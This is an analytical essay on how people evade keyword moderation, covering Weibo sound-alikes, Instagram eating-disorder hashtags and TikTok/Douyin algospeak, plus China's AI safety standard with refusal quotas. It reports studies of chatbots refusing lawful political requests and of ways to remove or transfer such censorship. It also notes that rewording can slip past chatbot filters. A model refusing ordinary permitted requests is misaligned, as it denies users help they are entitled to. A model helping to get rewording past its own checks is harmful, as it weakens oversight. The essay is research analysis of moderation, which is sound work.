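Chinese gives writers unusually many ways around a word list because so many of its written words sound alike. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, counted 12,166 different characters in Weibo posts but only 419 sounds, ignoring tone. Users already took advantage of this by writing "river crab" for the similar-sounding word "harmonise", which was itself slang for censorship.

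To test how well such a substitution worked, the researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and made a second version of each, replacing the sensitive words with sound-alikes. They posted all 1,216 from 12 new accounts and checked whether each post was still visible every minute for 48 hours after it went up.

| | Original wording | Sound-alike wording |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
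| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed one by one | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before such a removal | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |
| Visible at first but gone by 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |

The altered posts lasted three times as long before removal, but about 41% of the visible posts in each group were gone by the end. The threefold figure covers only posts that Weibo removed individually, which excludes 195 of the 226 unaltered posts that vanished. Many of those probably disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the account, as it did with six of the 12 accounts. Only 62 of the altered posts disappeared that way. The figure therefore compares 177 altered posts with 31 rather unrepresentative originals.

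The experiment was also a limited test of the automatic check, since 91% of the posts became visible even in their original wording, against 95% of the altered ones. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues did not have Weibo's keyword list and inferred the sensitive words largely from statistics. Their accounts had no followers, and some of the posts were about events long past. Weibo removed posts about recent events more often, so it had probably stopped looking for some of the older topics.

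To test whether the altered posts still made sense, the researchers recruited 22 native speakers online and had three of them read each post. They told the readers that some words had been replaced by sound-alikes. The readers reported difficulty in 52 of 1,824 readings, and at least two of the three readers understood the post in 605 of 608 cases. But they could name all the original words in only 30% of the readings. In most readings, then, people said they could follow the post from its context without identifying every replaced word.

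Human censors can use the same context to understand a reworded post, which explains why rewording delayed censorship but didn't prevent it. Rewording could get a post past the word list, or at least further back in the review queue. Even a few hours may be useful on a service where news spreads fast. The delay would matter even more with a chatbot, because a company that reviews a conversation afterwards can close the account but cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

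### Why false positives limit a keyword list

Weibo could have caught the altered posts automatically by adding every sound-alike to its list. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated what that would cost. They searched 11.7 million ordinary public posts for the sound-alikes and found that those for an average keyword matched 5,510 posts. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so the daily number of false positives for one keyword would be

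5,510 × (100,000,000 ÷ 11,712,617) ≈ 47,000

The researchers had 422 keywords, which brings the total to

47,000 × 422 ≈ 20 million

or about a fifth of all the posts on Weibo each day. If Weibo had people check the matches instead of blocking them, and each person read 50 posts a minute, one keyword would take 940 minutes, or more than 15 hours of work a day. All 422 would take about 6,600 hours, which is more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

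These totals are rough. The figure of 20 million is too high because a post that matches the sound-alikes of two keywords counts twice. But the 47,000 posts for each keyword is an average over its possible substitutes, so a list that banned all of them would catch more. The labour also looks less prohibitive beside the 50,000 or more censors that King and colleagues estimated for the whole industry, whereas blocking the matches outright seems unworkable.

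The difficulty is not one of detection. Suppose 100 people a day wrote about a banned subject using sound-alikes for one keyword. A list with all those sound-alikes on it would catch every one of the 100 posts, along with more than 47,000 others. The share of flagged posts that deserved it would be at most

100 ÷ (100 + 47,000) ≈ 0.2%

Detection would be perfect, and the list would still be useless for automatic blocking, because Weibo exists to carry all the other posts.

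SpamAssassin's maintainers could write a rule against a misspelt drug name and block almost no legitimate email. Weibo's censors have a harder task when users replace a banned word with characters that also appear in ordinary conversation, because banning the substitute blocks innocent posts too. They can easily ban a popular coinage with no other use, or a long, rare phrase, so the substitutes that last are the ones people also use for ordinary purposes.

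Refusal training has a similar limit. A developer could teach a model to refuse every question that mentions poison. The model would then refuse most requests for help with a poisoning, but it would also turn away worried parents and crime novelists. Broad rules about words lead to this kind of over-refusal, which Chinese regulators have tried to cap.

### Keyword lists and refusal quotas in China's AI standard

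China's current standard for chatbots and similar services is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which all develop language models, helped draft it. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and copyright infringement.

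The standard requires companies to filter all their training data and names keyword matching as one method. Companies must also use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. If a model runs on the user's device, the company must use a keyword library or similar technology to check what the model writes, and must update the library whenever the device is online.

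The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. An appendix of reference methods turns this into numbers:

| What an assessment uses | Size and updating | Result expected |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly | – |
| Questions that test generated content | At least 2,000, updated at least monthly | At least 90% of sampled outputs free of the listed risks |
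| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, updated at least monthly | Refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, updated at least monthly | Refuses at most 5% of a sample |

An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of the last two sets. With exactly 300 from each, a model could wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15 and still pass.

The limit on wrong refusals matters because the questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on ethnicity, gender and health. Each subject needs only 20 questions in a set of at least 500, so a company might block every mention of one subject and still pass, but it would probably fail if it blocked several. In effect, the standard allows companies to keep a large word list but penalises them for relying on it too heavily.

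The two sets of questions do not fully test whether a model responds to words or to meaning, though. The appendix specifies topics and quantities but not wording. It does not require harmful questions in neutral language, or harmless questions that contain words from the keyword library, so a model that responds only to words could pass.

An earlier Chinese requirements document for AI already had sections on a keyword library and on refusal questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET connects the standards to the leadership's worry about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, but doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow the standards fully.

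### Whether political refusals come from filters or from training

A company that has to keep its chatbot off certain subjects can filter the model's inputs or outputs, or train the model to refuse. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it elsewhere avoids the filters on the company's servers but still gets the effects of the training. If a keyword filter produced a refusal, that refusal doesn't show whether the model itself reacts to words or to meaning.

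Researchers who see only a model's output have to guess the source of a refusal from its form. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from several countries about 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They sorted the refusals into error messages, canned refusals that recurred word for word, and refusals the model seemed to have composed. They assumed that errors and canned text came from a filter and that composed refusals came from fine-tuning. About 3% of the responses were refusals, and the models' omissions and refusals mostly related to the developer's home country.

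There is good evidence of filters around DeepSeek's models. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 politically sensitive topics to the R1 model through DeepSeek's own API, which sometimes returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the servers behind DeepSeek's official app that monitor questions and replies, and can interrupt or overwrite a reply on a sensitive subject.

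But R1 also refuses without those filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the downloadable version of the model, which anyone can run privately. They gathered questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that at least one of three models from OpenAI and Meta flagged as unsafe. They kept about 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. They also tested R1 on 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive topics, and it censored every question on 66 of them. The researchers ran the model without DeepSeek's servers, so the behaviour must have come from training.

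Only 2.7% of the censored replies in the main collection were open refusals. The rest were stock statements praising China or its government's position, which R1 gave without its usual written reasoning. A study that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of the censored replies. The open refusals also undermine an assumption made by Noels and colleagues. R1 could produce a stock sentence of apology from its own weights, so word-for-word repetition does not prove that there is a filter.

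Naseh and colleagues put the same questions to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, and it censored 13% of them. This suggests that much of R1's behaviour came from its own later training, although the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because the researchers chose questions that R1 censored. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs censored 0.3% or less. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as showing that R1's censorship transfers to such models, but those figures show very little transfer.

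The researchers showed that training could easily transfer R1's censorship to another model. They trained a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its scores in mathematics and science. It also began to censor questions about other Chinese subjects that the added examples had not covered. A rule tied only to the word "Taiwan" would not have had that effect. But the model may have learned to react to a group of related words, and the experiment did not test questions that avoided them.

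Political refusals also seem to be partly separate from refusals of dangerous requests. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) reported that intervening on a Qwen model's internal activations could remove its political refusals while leaving its safety refusals in place. The political refusals therefore depend on something inside that model and not just on an external filter.

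It is harder to tell from a model's answers alone whether a refusal reflects safety training or political censorship. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) reduced politically sensitive prompts to their topics and asked seven models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal as censorship because the question asked for nothing harmful. Most of the models, which came from several countries, refused some of these questions. The test resembles those that put alarming words in a harmless request, and the refusals are what we would expect if the models followed a rule that matches words about a topic.

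In the most detailed experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented place. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

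These comparisons within each model are much stronger evidence than comparisons between countries. When Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models were more reluctant than American ones about political harms in particular, the result was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

They could not tell whether filters or training produced the refusals, and they also counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals. Changing the setting of a request also doesn't show whether the refusals depend on its words or its meaning. Replacing "Washington" with "Beijing" changes both a word and what the request is about, so a filter with Chinese city names on its list and a model that understands Chinese politics could produce the same gap. A request that made the Chinese setting clear without naming any place would help to distinguish them.

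In the second part of the experiment, the Chinese models treated collective action as more sensitive than opinion, as the human censors did in 2013. They refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They also refused requests to organise support for the government more often than requests to voice it. The word "organise" alone doesn't explain this, because the same change in non-political requests raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

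Unlike the censors, the models also blocked criticism. Across the three settings combined, they refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models in Chinese to classify the requests, three of the four could tell such criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time. The models therefore refused more criticism than errors in telling the two apart would explain. Liu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including overcautious training on related harms and the makeup of the training data. Another is that developers expect more trouble from an answer they should have blocked than from one they blocked needlessly. Government-run sites had the same incentive in 2013, when they held many harmless posts for review.

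When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the preference against organising was about as strong as in English, but the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. The models also deflected more, for instance by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English. Assessments against the standard's refusal quotas could also miss deflections if an assessor records a polite one as an answer.

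## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder hashtags

In 2012 Instagram tried to stop people promoting eating disorders, mainly by making their posts harder to find, which was a milder measure than Weibo's deletions. Users respelled the restricted words, and the researchers who measured this concluded that the ban had backfired. There is good evidence that the ban led to the respelling, but much weaker evidence that it made the community more harmful.

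### What Instagram changed

Pro-eating-disorder posts present an illness such as anorexia as a way of life. Users labelled them with hashtags, words preceded by #, so that others could find them by searching for the tag. In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of such blogs on Tumblr. Gerrard (2018) reports in *Beyond the hashtag* that by May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced restrictions.

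In April 2012, Instagram stopped returning search results for several tags, though people could still add them to photos, as The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012) reported. Instagram also said it would disable, without warning, any account that urged people to embrace an eating disorder, but it exempted accounts about recovery. Other tags stayed searchable, with a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help.

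### Seventeen tags and 672 variants

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied about 2.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. The ban blocked the researchers' searches too, so they started with nine related tags that Instagram had not banned and looked at which other tags appeared alongside them. They removed tags that were ambiguous or about recovery and used the remaining 72 to collect posts. Instagram had banned 17 of the most popular tags in the collection or put them behind a warning. The researchers then used search patterns and manual checks to identify 672 variants of those 17 tags, an average of about 40 each.

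The variants became more complex over time. Posts that used them got 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and the other tags on those posts referred more often to self-harm and vulnerability. Chancellor said that people had "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". In the vocabulary Pu and Webb use for spam, those terms would be nearly extinct. But 49% of the posts still carried at least one of the 17 original tags, though some of these posts dated from before the ban and Instagram had put only a warning on some of the tags.

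The study had no control group, so it could not show whether spellings would have drifted without the ban. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) later supplied a comparison by searching for the same tags and variants on Twitter, which had not restricted them. The search found 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014.

| | Instagram | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
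| Restricted the tags | Yes | No |
| Posts with at least one variant | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Change after April 2012 | Up 13.1 percentage points | 3.4 points, not statistically significant |

This makes it likely that the ban caused much of the change on Instagram, but the comparison with Twitter is imperfect. The researchers took their list of variants from Instagram posts, so they would have missed any spelling used only on Twitter, and their Twitter sample covers only three months before the ban.

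The word "variant" also covers more than evasion. Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must add, remove or replace to turn it into the original. "Choklat" is three edits from "chocolate". Two of the three most common variants at a distance of one edit were "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", ordinary English that people would use without wanting to hide anything. If the averages for the two periods are comparable, more than a third of Instagram posts already contained a "variant" before the ban. The 13-point rise is therefore a better measure of displacement, the community's move from restricted terms to substitutes, than the total of 672.

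### Whether the ban made things worse

Georgia Tech's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, added in its headline that banning words "makes it worse", and reported that the new spellings had increased participation by as much as 30%. But the study compared posts that used the variants with posts that used the original tags, and different people may have written the two groups of posts.

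Suppose that a community's committed members get 12 likes per post and its casual members get 10. If a ban prompts only the committed members to change their spelling, posts with variant spellings will get 20% more likes than the rest, even though nobody has become more popular. Stewart and colleagues did find that people who stayed active for at least ten weeks were more likely to use variants than those who left sooner, but only by about 4%.

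Stewart and colleagues also compared posts by the same person, which removes lasting differences in popularity, and controlled for the number of tags on each post. With these controls, using a variant had no detectable effect on likes or comments. Each additional edit to a tag was associated with roughly 1.3% more likes, so a tag four edits from the original would get about 5% more, but additional edits had no effect on comments. They see the extra likes as support for the 2016 result, but their figures suggest that most of the original 15 to 30% reflected who was posting and how many tags they used.

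Deleted posts could explain some of the difference in self-harm content. The researchers collected their data in late 2014, after Instagram and its users had been removing posts for years. If 200 of 1,000 posts under an original tag concern self-harm and moderators delete 100 of those 200, the share among the surviving posts falls from 20% to 11%. A group that escaped the moderators by moving to a new spelling would still show 20%, so it would look almost twice as troubled even though it hadn't changed. Nobody knows how many posts Instagram deleted, or under which tags. The people in most distress may also have been the most determined to stay in touch.

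Most of the change came from newcomers. People in their first ten weeks used the most heavily altered tags, and individuals gradually returned to more standard spelling the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged. Some may instead have been returning members who had become more cautious after Instagram closed their earlier accounts.

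Neither study measured how many people never found the community because the obvious search returned no results. Gerrard thinks hashtag bans are designed for these people, who are curious but not yet part of a network. A dataset of people who post cannot show whether the bans worked on them.

Instagram's own search seems to have weakened the ban. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, said that a search after the ban produced dozens of similar terms that Instagram had not censored. Years later, the children's advocacy group Fairplay found that Instagram suggested workarounds to teenagers who typed a blocked phrase about starving themselves. The Georgia Tech team would have preferred to leave the tags searchable and add links to help, or to suggest terms about recovery. Instagram has since adopted part of this. Its owner, Meta, says that since February 2021 the app has shown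 expert-backed resources to people who search for eating-disorder content.

### From altered tags to no tags

Gerrard looked for posts that a study of hashtags would miss. Instagram blocked searches for certain tags but not for accounts with the same words in their names or profiles, so Gerrard searched for those and found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics related to eating disorders and collected 50 more accounts that the site recommended. Of the 2,612 posts Gerrard examined, 779 (30%) had a hashtag. The share was 35% on Instagram and 22% on Tumblr.

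Users recognised one another by other signs, such as a particular style of photograph or the phrasing of a profile. Some profiles also included a denial, such as "not-pro-anything", which Gerrard interprets as a message to moderators. These users aimed to be "partially visible", so that sympathetic users could find their accounts and moderators would pass over them.

In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard describes a progression from respelled tags to posts without hashtags "or other textual clues". Many individual posts did lack such clues, but Gerrard found the Instagram accounts through explicit words in their names and profiles. These users had moved their text to a place Instagram did not check, and the sample would miss anyone who had dropped text entirely. There is also no count of posts without hashtags from before 2012, and many people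 leave hashtags off photos for no particular reason, so their absence may not be a response to the ban.

Posts without text are harder to moderate. A black-and-white photo of a slender body could come from a fitness account or a pro-eating-disorder one, and the moderator may have a few seconds to decide. Gerrard also argues that only a minority of people in these communities promote eating disorders. Many want company or support, and one account may mix posts about recovery with posts that discourage it.

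A ban on searching for tags also doesn't affect people who no longer search for them. Pinterest began recommending related images to Gerrard, and sent emails almost daily, although Gerrard had not posted anything or followed anyone. This happens on newer services too. For the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, researchers opened TikTok accounts as 13-year-old boys and followed the recommendations. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules, some by promoting extreme diets. The page does not give the number of accounts.

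### Why moderators can learn a community's code

A hashtag connects people only if they all use the same spelling, so a community has to settle on a limited number of codes that newcomers can discover. Moderators can discover them in the same way. Chancellor and colleagues found 672 variants without access to Instagram's internal data.

Outsiders can also learn to recognise unlabelled images, though it takes longer. Gerrard learned to recognise the signs after what the article calls "a long time". A community could protect its code by sharing it only among trusted members, but then newcomers would find it hard to join.

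As with Weibo's sound-alikes, a moderator who knows a code may still be unable to block it without blocking innocent posts. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes users who choose innocent words for this reason. Videos are even harder to block because the meaning may depend on a combination of image, text and sound. The paper's example is a picture of an empty bowl with the caption "breakfast" and a slow song about wanting a perfect body. Each is harmless alone, so a filter that checks them one at a time will pass all three.

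They propose a collection of labelled videos that would keep growing as the codes change. People recovering from eating disorders, who still come across this material in their feeds, would explain what a reference means, and clinicians would judge whether it encourages illness. This could shorten the delay in identifying new codes, because academic studies of such content can take more than one or two years to appear. So far the team has a labelled dataset covering one year of TikTok and a prototype for the continuing version, but no results on whether it improves detection.

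Chatbot users are much less limited by the need for a shared code than Instagram users were. Only the model has to interpret a reworded request, so there may be no popular spelling for a developer to notice. But the model must interpret the request correctly to give a useful answer, and a check that draws on the same interpretation could in principle recognise the request too.

### Whether stricter platforms do better

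*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared three services with different moderation policies. Twitter, now X, was the most lenient. TikTok sent people who searched for pro-anorexia terms to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders in 2018. The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets, 14,816 TikTok videos with their comments, and posts from 46 Reddit forums.

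Lerman and colleagues found clusters of pro-anorexia users on Twitter who mostly reposted one another and had little contact with anyone else. Discussion on TikTok and Reddit focused more on recovery and was more closely connected to mainstream subjects such as fitness. On all three, people vented their distress and received warm replies, so that kind of support had survived on the stricter services. They conclude that moderation can disrupt harmful communities.

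The direction of this result is plausible, but the method makes the stricter services look better. The researchers searched TikTok with the same keywords they used on Twitter, and read the videos' descriptions without examining the videos themselves. If strict moderation had pushed TikTok's users towards disguised words or unlabelled images, as Gerrard believes happened on Instagram, this search would have missed much of what they posted. The services also differ in their users and design, and the study could not map who interacted with whom on TikTok. It did find misspelt tags on TikTok videos about recovery, which may mean that people the policy was supposed to help also felt they had to evade it.

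TikTok has continued to block tags. It told Michigan Public (2025) that it had stopped showing search results for #skinnytok by June 2025 because the tag was linked to unhealthy weight loss. A year later, Kurier's *SkinnyTok* (2026) reported that the trend was still spreading and that Instagram had issued a warning about an influencer's photograph. The block may still have slowed the trend, since nobody knows how far it would have spread otherwise.

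Studies of Reddit are better evidence of cause because they follow the same users before and after a moderation measure, though they concern hateful and abusive language. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two forums that Reddit had made harder to reach without closing them, much as Instagram did with its tags. Existing users' use of racist and misogynistic language did not change.

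Closing forums seems to do more than banning hashtags. After Reddit banned several hate forums in 2015, the members who stayed on the site cut their hate speech by at least 80%, according to an earlier study that *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) discusses alongside the Instagram research. The effect was much smaller when Reddit later closed nearly 2,000 communities. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) followed 17,000 affected users and found that 15.6% left Reddit, while those who remained became 6.6% less toxic on average. But the toxicity of about 5% of users rose by more than 70%, and a study of only those users would have concluded that the ban made things worse.

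## Coded words on TikTok and Douyin

Instagram users could tell which tags the service had restricted because searching for them returned nothing. On the video service TikTok, many people avoid words that nobody has told them are restricted. They write "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex" because they believe TikTok's software would remove a video containing the ordinary word or show it to fewer people.

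Algospeak is the use of altered spellings, symbols or substitute words to avoid automated moderation. It was already spreading on YouTube, Instagram and Twitch as well as TikTok in April 2022, when the journalist Taylor Lorenz described it (quoted in Language Log's *Algospeak*). *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) contrasts it with encryption, which hides a message from other people. Algospeak is meant to hide a message from machines while letting as many people as possible understand it.

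Much of the coded language concerns subjects that the platforms allow. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes Evie Plumb, a sex educator whose health videos TikTok repeatedly flagged, although the platform does not explicitly ban their subject. Plumb began disguising words for sex and body parts, and also lost an account because of the repeated flags.

### What 19 creators believed TikTok punished

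*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) draws on interviews in June and July 2022 with 19 TikTok creators who used such codes. They lived in the United States, Britain and Canada and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. TikTok had notified most of them at least once that a video broke its rules, for instance on harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. It had also removed videos, temporarily blocked some of them from uploading and banned some accounts.

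The creators said all these videos were harmless. One queer creator used an anti-gay slur in the reclaimed sense common among gay people, and TikTok took the videos down as hate speech. Another made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok classed one that contained the written word "harassment" as harassment and took it down. Videos with the word disguised stayed up. From experiences like these, most of the creators concluded that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. Some thought it searched speech too.

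They complained that the system seemed to ignore context and that its penalties sometimes followed no pattern they could find. They said it left up abuse and sexually explicit videos while removing videos that discussed racism or taught anatomy. Several also thought it was harder on Black, gay, transgender and disabled people. In an interview with Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said that in her own research, the people most afraid of suppression mainly came from marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether its moderation is harder on these groups.

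The creators still wanted people to find their videos, so they often adopted codes they had seen others use and put them in captions and hashtags, where viewers would recognise them. People could evidently find the videos this way, because Klug and colleagues recruited their interviewees by searching TikTok for 70 known codes. Several creators thought TikTok had learned the common codes, and some had moved on to emojis, gestures or whispering. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) also documents codes in writing, speech and video.

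Five of the 19 creators believed TikTok had shadowbanned them, meaning it had hidden their videos without telling them. Three others suspected that people blamed shadowbanning whenever a video did badly, and one of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Several resented having to use algospeak, and one said that avoiding the software took more time than making good videos.

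We can learn a lot from the interviews about why people use coded words, but little about how common those reasons are. Klug and colleagues sought only people who already used codes, and fewer than one in ten of those they contacted agreed to talk. The claim that the removed videos were harmless also rests largely on the creators' own descriptions.

### Whether the forbidden words are forbidden

A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that YouTube has no list of banned or restricted words (*The words you can't say on the internet*, 2025). Meta and TikTok also denied the practice. BBC News gives reasons to distrust these assurances. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people they considered ugly, poor or disabled, though TikTok said it had since dropped the policy. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025.

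Some word filters have probably existed as well. *Censorship by TikTok*, an encyclopedia article, cites a German newspaper's 2022 report that TikTok had replaced terms such as "labor camp" with asterisks in automatic subtitles. That would be a keyword filter, but it isn't evidence that videos containing those terms reached fewer people.

People also use codes where there is no sign of suppression. In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a nonexistent music festival in Los Angeles to refer to protests against immigration raids, because they thought the platforms were hiding videos of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic said that TikTok generally allows coverage of protests, and BBC News reports that there was no evidence of suppression. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, so the "festival" videos did better than ordinary videos about the protests, and this persuaded people that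 the censorship was real.

A belief like this is hard to correct from experience. Someone who always writes "unalive" never finds out what would have happened to a video with "kill" in it. If the video does well, they credit the code word, and if it does badly, they may blame some other word. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, suggests that the punishment may only be perceived, and that nobody is willing to test this by using the forbidden word. Interviews can't replace the obvious test, which is to post the same videos in plain and coded wording, as Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues did with posts on Weibo.

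### Altered captions in 200,913 film summaries

The largest count of these alterations comes from China, where people had long disguised words to get past keyword censorship. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) studied "movie recaps", videos in which a narrator retells the plot of a film. The plots are often violent, and the captions are embedded in the video image. Creators tend to alter words in the captions but not in the narration, so listeners still hear the original words.

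Zhao wanted to study Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but used YouTube videos because they are easier to collect. The sample contained 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also posted on Douyin under the same name and usually had a much larger audience there. Software extracted the captions. GPT-4o then looked for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and suggested the original word for each. Zhao checked every suggestion by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

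About 80% of the channels had altered at least one term, but only 15% of the videos contained one. For each topic, Zhao calculated

alteration rate = altered occurrences ÷ (altered + unaltered occurrences)

Words about killing had the highest rate of alteration, at 5.5% (20,802 of 377,658 occurrences). Across all topics, creators altered 89,765 of about 3.3 million occurrences of the dictionary's words, or 2.7%. About 30% of channels altered these words more than a tenth of the time.

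The last two columns compare videos that contained a paid advertisement with other videos from the same channels on the same day.

| Topic | Altered occurrences | Rate in all videos | Rate in videos with an advertisement | Rate in same-day videos without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
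| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The last row looks odd in a list of violent subjects. China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and regulators have punished many online sellers for making them. Film narrators who disguise "first" are apparently applying this advertising rule to storytelling. They also disguise "last", which in Chinese begins with the character for "most", so a keyword filter for superlatives would catch it even when the narrator is only saying that the hero dies last.

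To find out what creators might fear, Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran them through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check text before posting. Cizhua most often flagged the altered terms as uncivilised or violent language, while Check51 most often flagged them because of advertising law or past penalties. Check51 flagged the Chinese word for "last" because it contains the character for "most", but Cizhua's explanation allowed such words when they describe the order of events.

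But the tools were a poor guide to which words creators altered. Together, they flagged only 61 of the 171 altered words in the sample. Most of the words they flagged, 947 from Cizhua and 3,116 from Check51, were ones the creators had left unaltered. Zhao points out that the companies selling these tools have a reason to flag too much, because a customer will notice a missed word more than a needless warning.

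Douyin says much of this effort is unnecessary. Its vice president, Liang Li, said the restrictions on wording apply to people selling goods, not to ordinary users, and blamed unofficial guides for spreading lists of supposedly sensitive words. Douyin also says it can recognise altered words. Creators kept altering them, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust. Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than moderation itself does.

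### The unexpected result about advertisements

In a statistical model of 142,036 videos from 70 channels, which allowed each channel its own usual level of alteration, videos with a paid advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than those without one. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the rate was 3.11 points lower. Zhao had expected a higher rate, since creators with an advertisement had more to lose and would be more careful. The number of followers and likes made no clear difference.

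Creators altered words about weapons, police and drugs less than half as often in videos with advertisements as in their other videos from the same day, but they altered superlatives more often. Zhao suggests that they concentrated on the subjects platforms had explicitly warned about. The superlatives fit this explanation, but there may be a simpler one. Advertisements are full of words like "first" and "most", and the data included their captions, so some creators may have been obeying a real law that applied only to the advertisements.

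Nobody has explained why the same creators were less cautious about weapons and police. Only 498 videos contained an advertisement, and they came from 26 channels, so a few creators' habits could have a large effect on the results. Zhao compared channels before and after their first advertisement and found no significant change.

The study also has broader limits. Creators often upload the same version of a video to every service, so a YouTube caption may reflect the rules of the strictest one, but Zhao could not confirm which service that was. Creators who repost on YouTube may also differ from those who post only on Douyin. Zhao counted only Latin letters that replaced Chinese characters, and left out emojis, omitted words and substitutes written in ordinary Chinese, so the true amount of algospeak is higher. Film summaries probably contain more algospeak than most kinds of video. The dictionary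 has almost no political terms, and Zhao thinks this is because creators avoid political subjects altogether. If so, the most strictly moderated subjects would produce the least algospeak.

### How harmless users hide harmful ones

In email, a disguised word was good evidence of spam. On TikTok and Douyin, it is much weaker evidence about the person using it, because sex educators and film narrators have a reason to disguise words, or think they do.

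An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a sensitive subject are harmful, and that 80 of those use a coded word. If 1% of the 9,900 harmless posts also use it, the share of coded posts that are harmful is

80 ÷ (80 + 99) ≈ 45%

which would make the code a useful reason to look more closely. If fear of the filter leads 20% of the harmless posters to use it, the share becomes

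80 ÷ (80 + 1,980) ≈ 4%

The harmful posts haven't changed. A moderator who blocks the code now removes 1,980 harmless posts to catch 80 harmful ones, and those removals give more people a reason to invent new codes.

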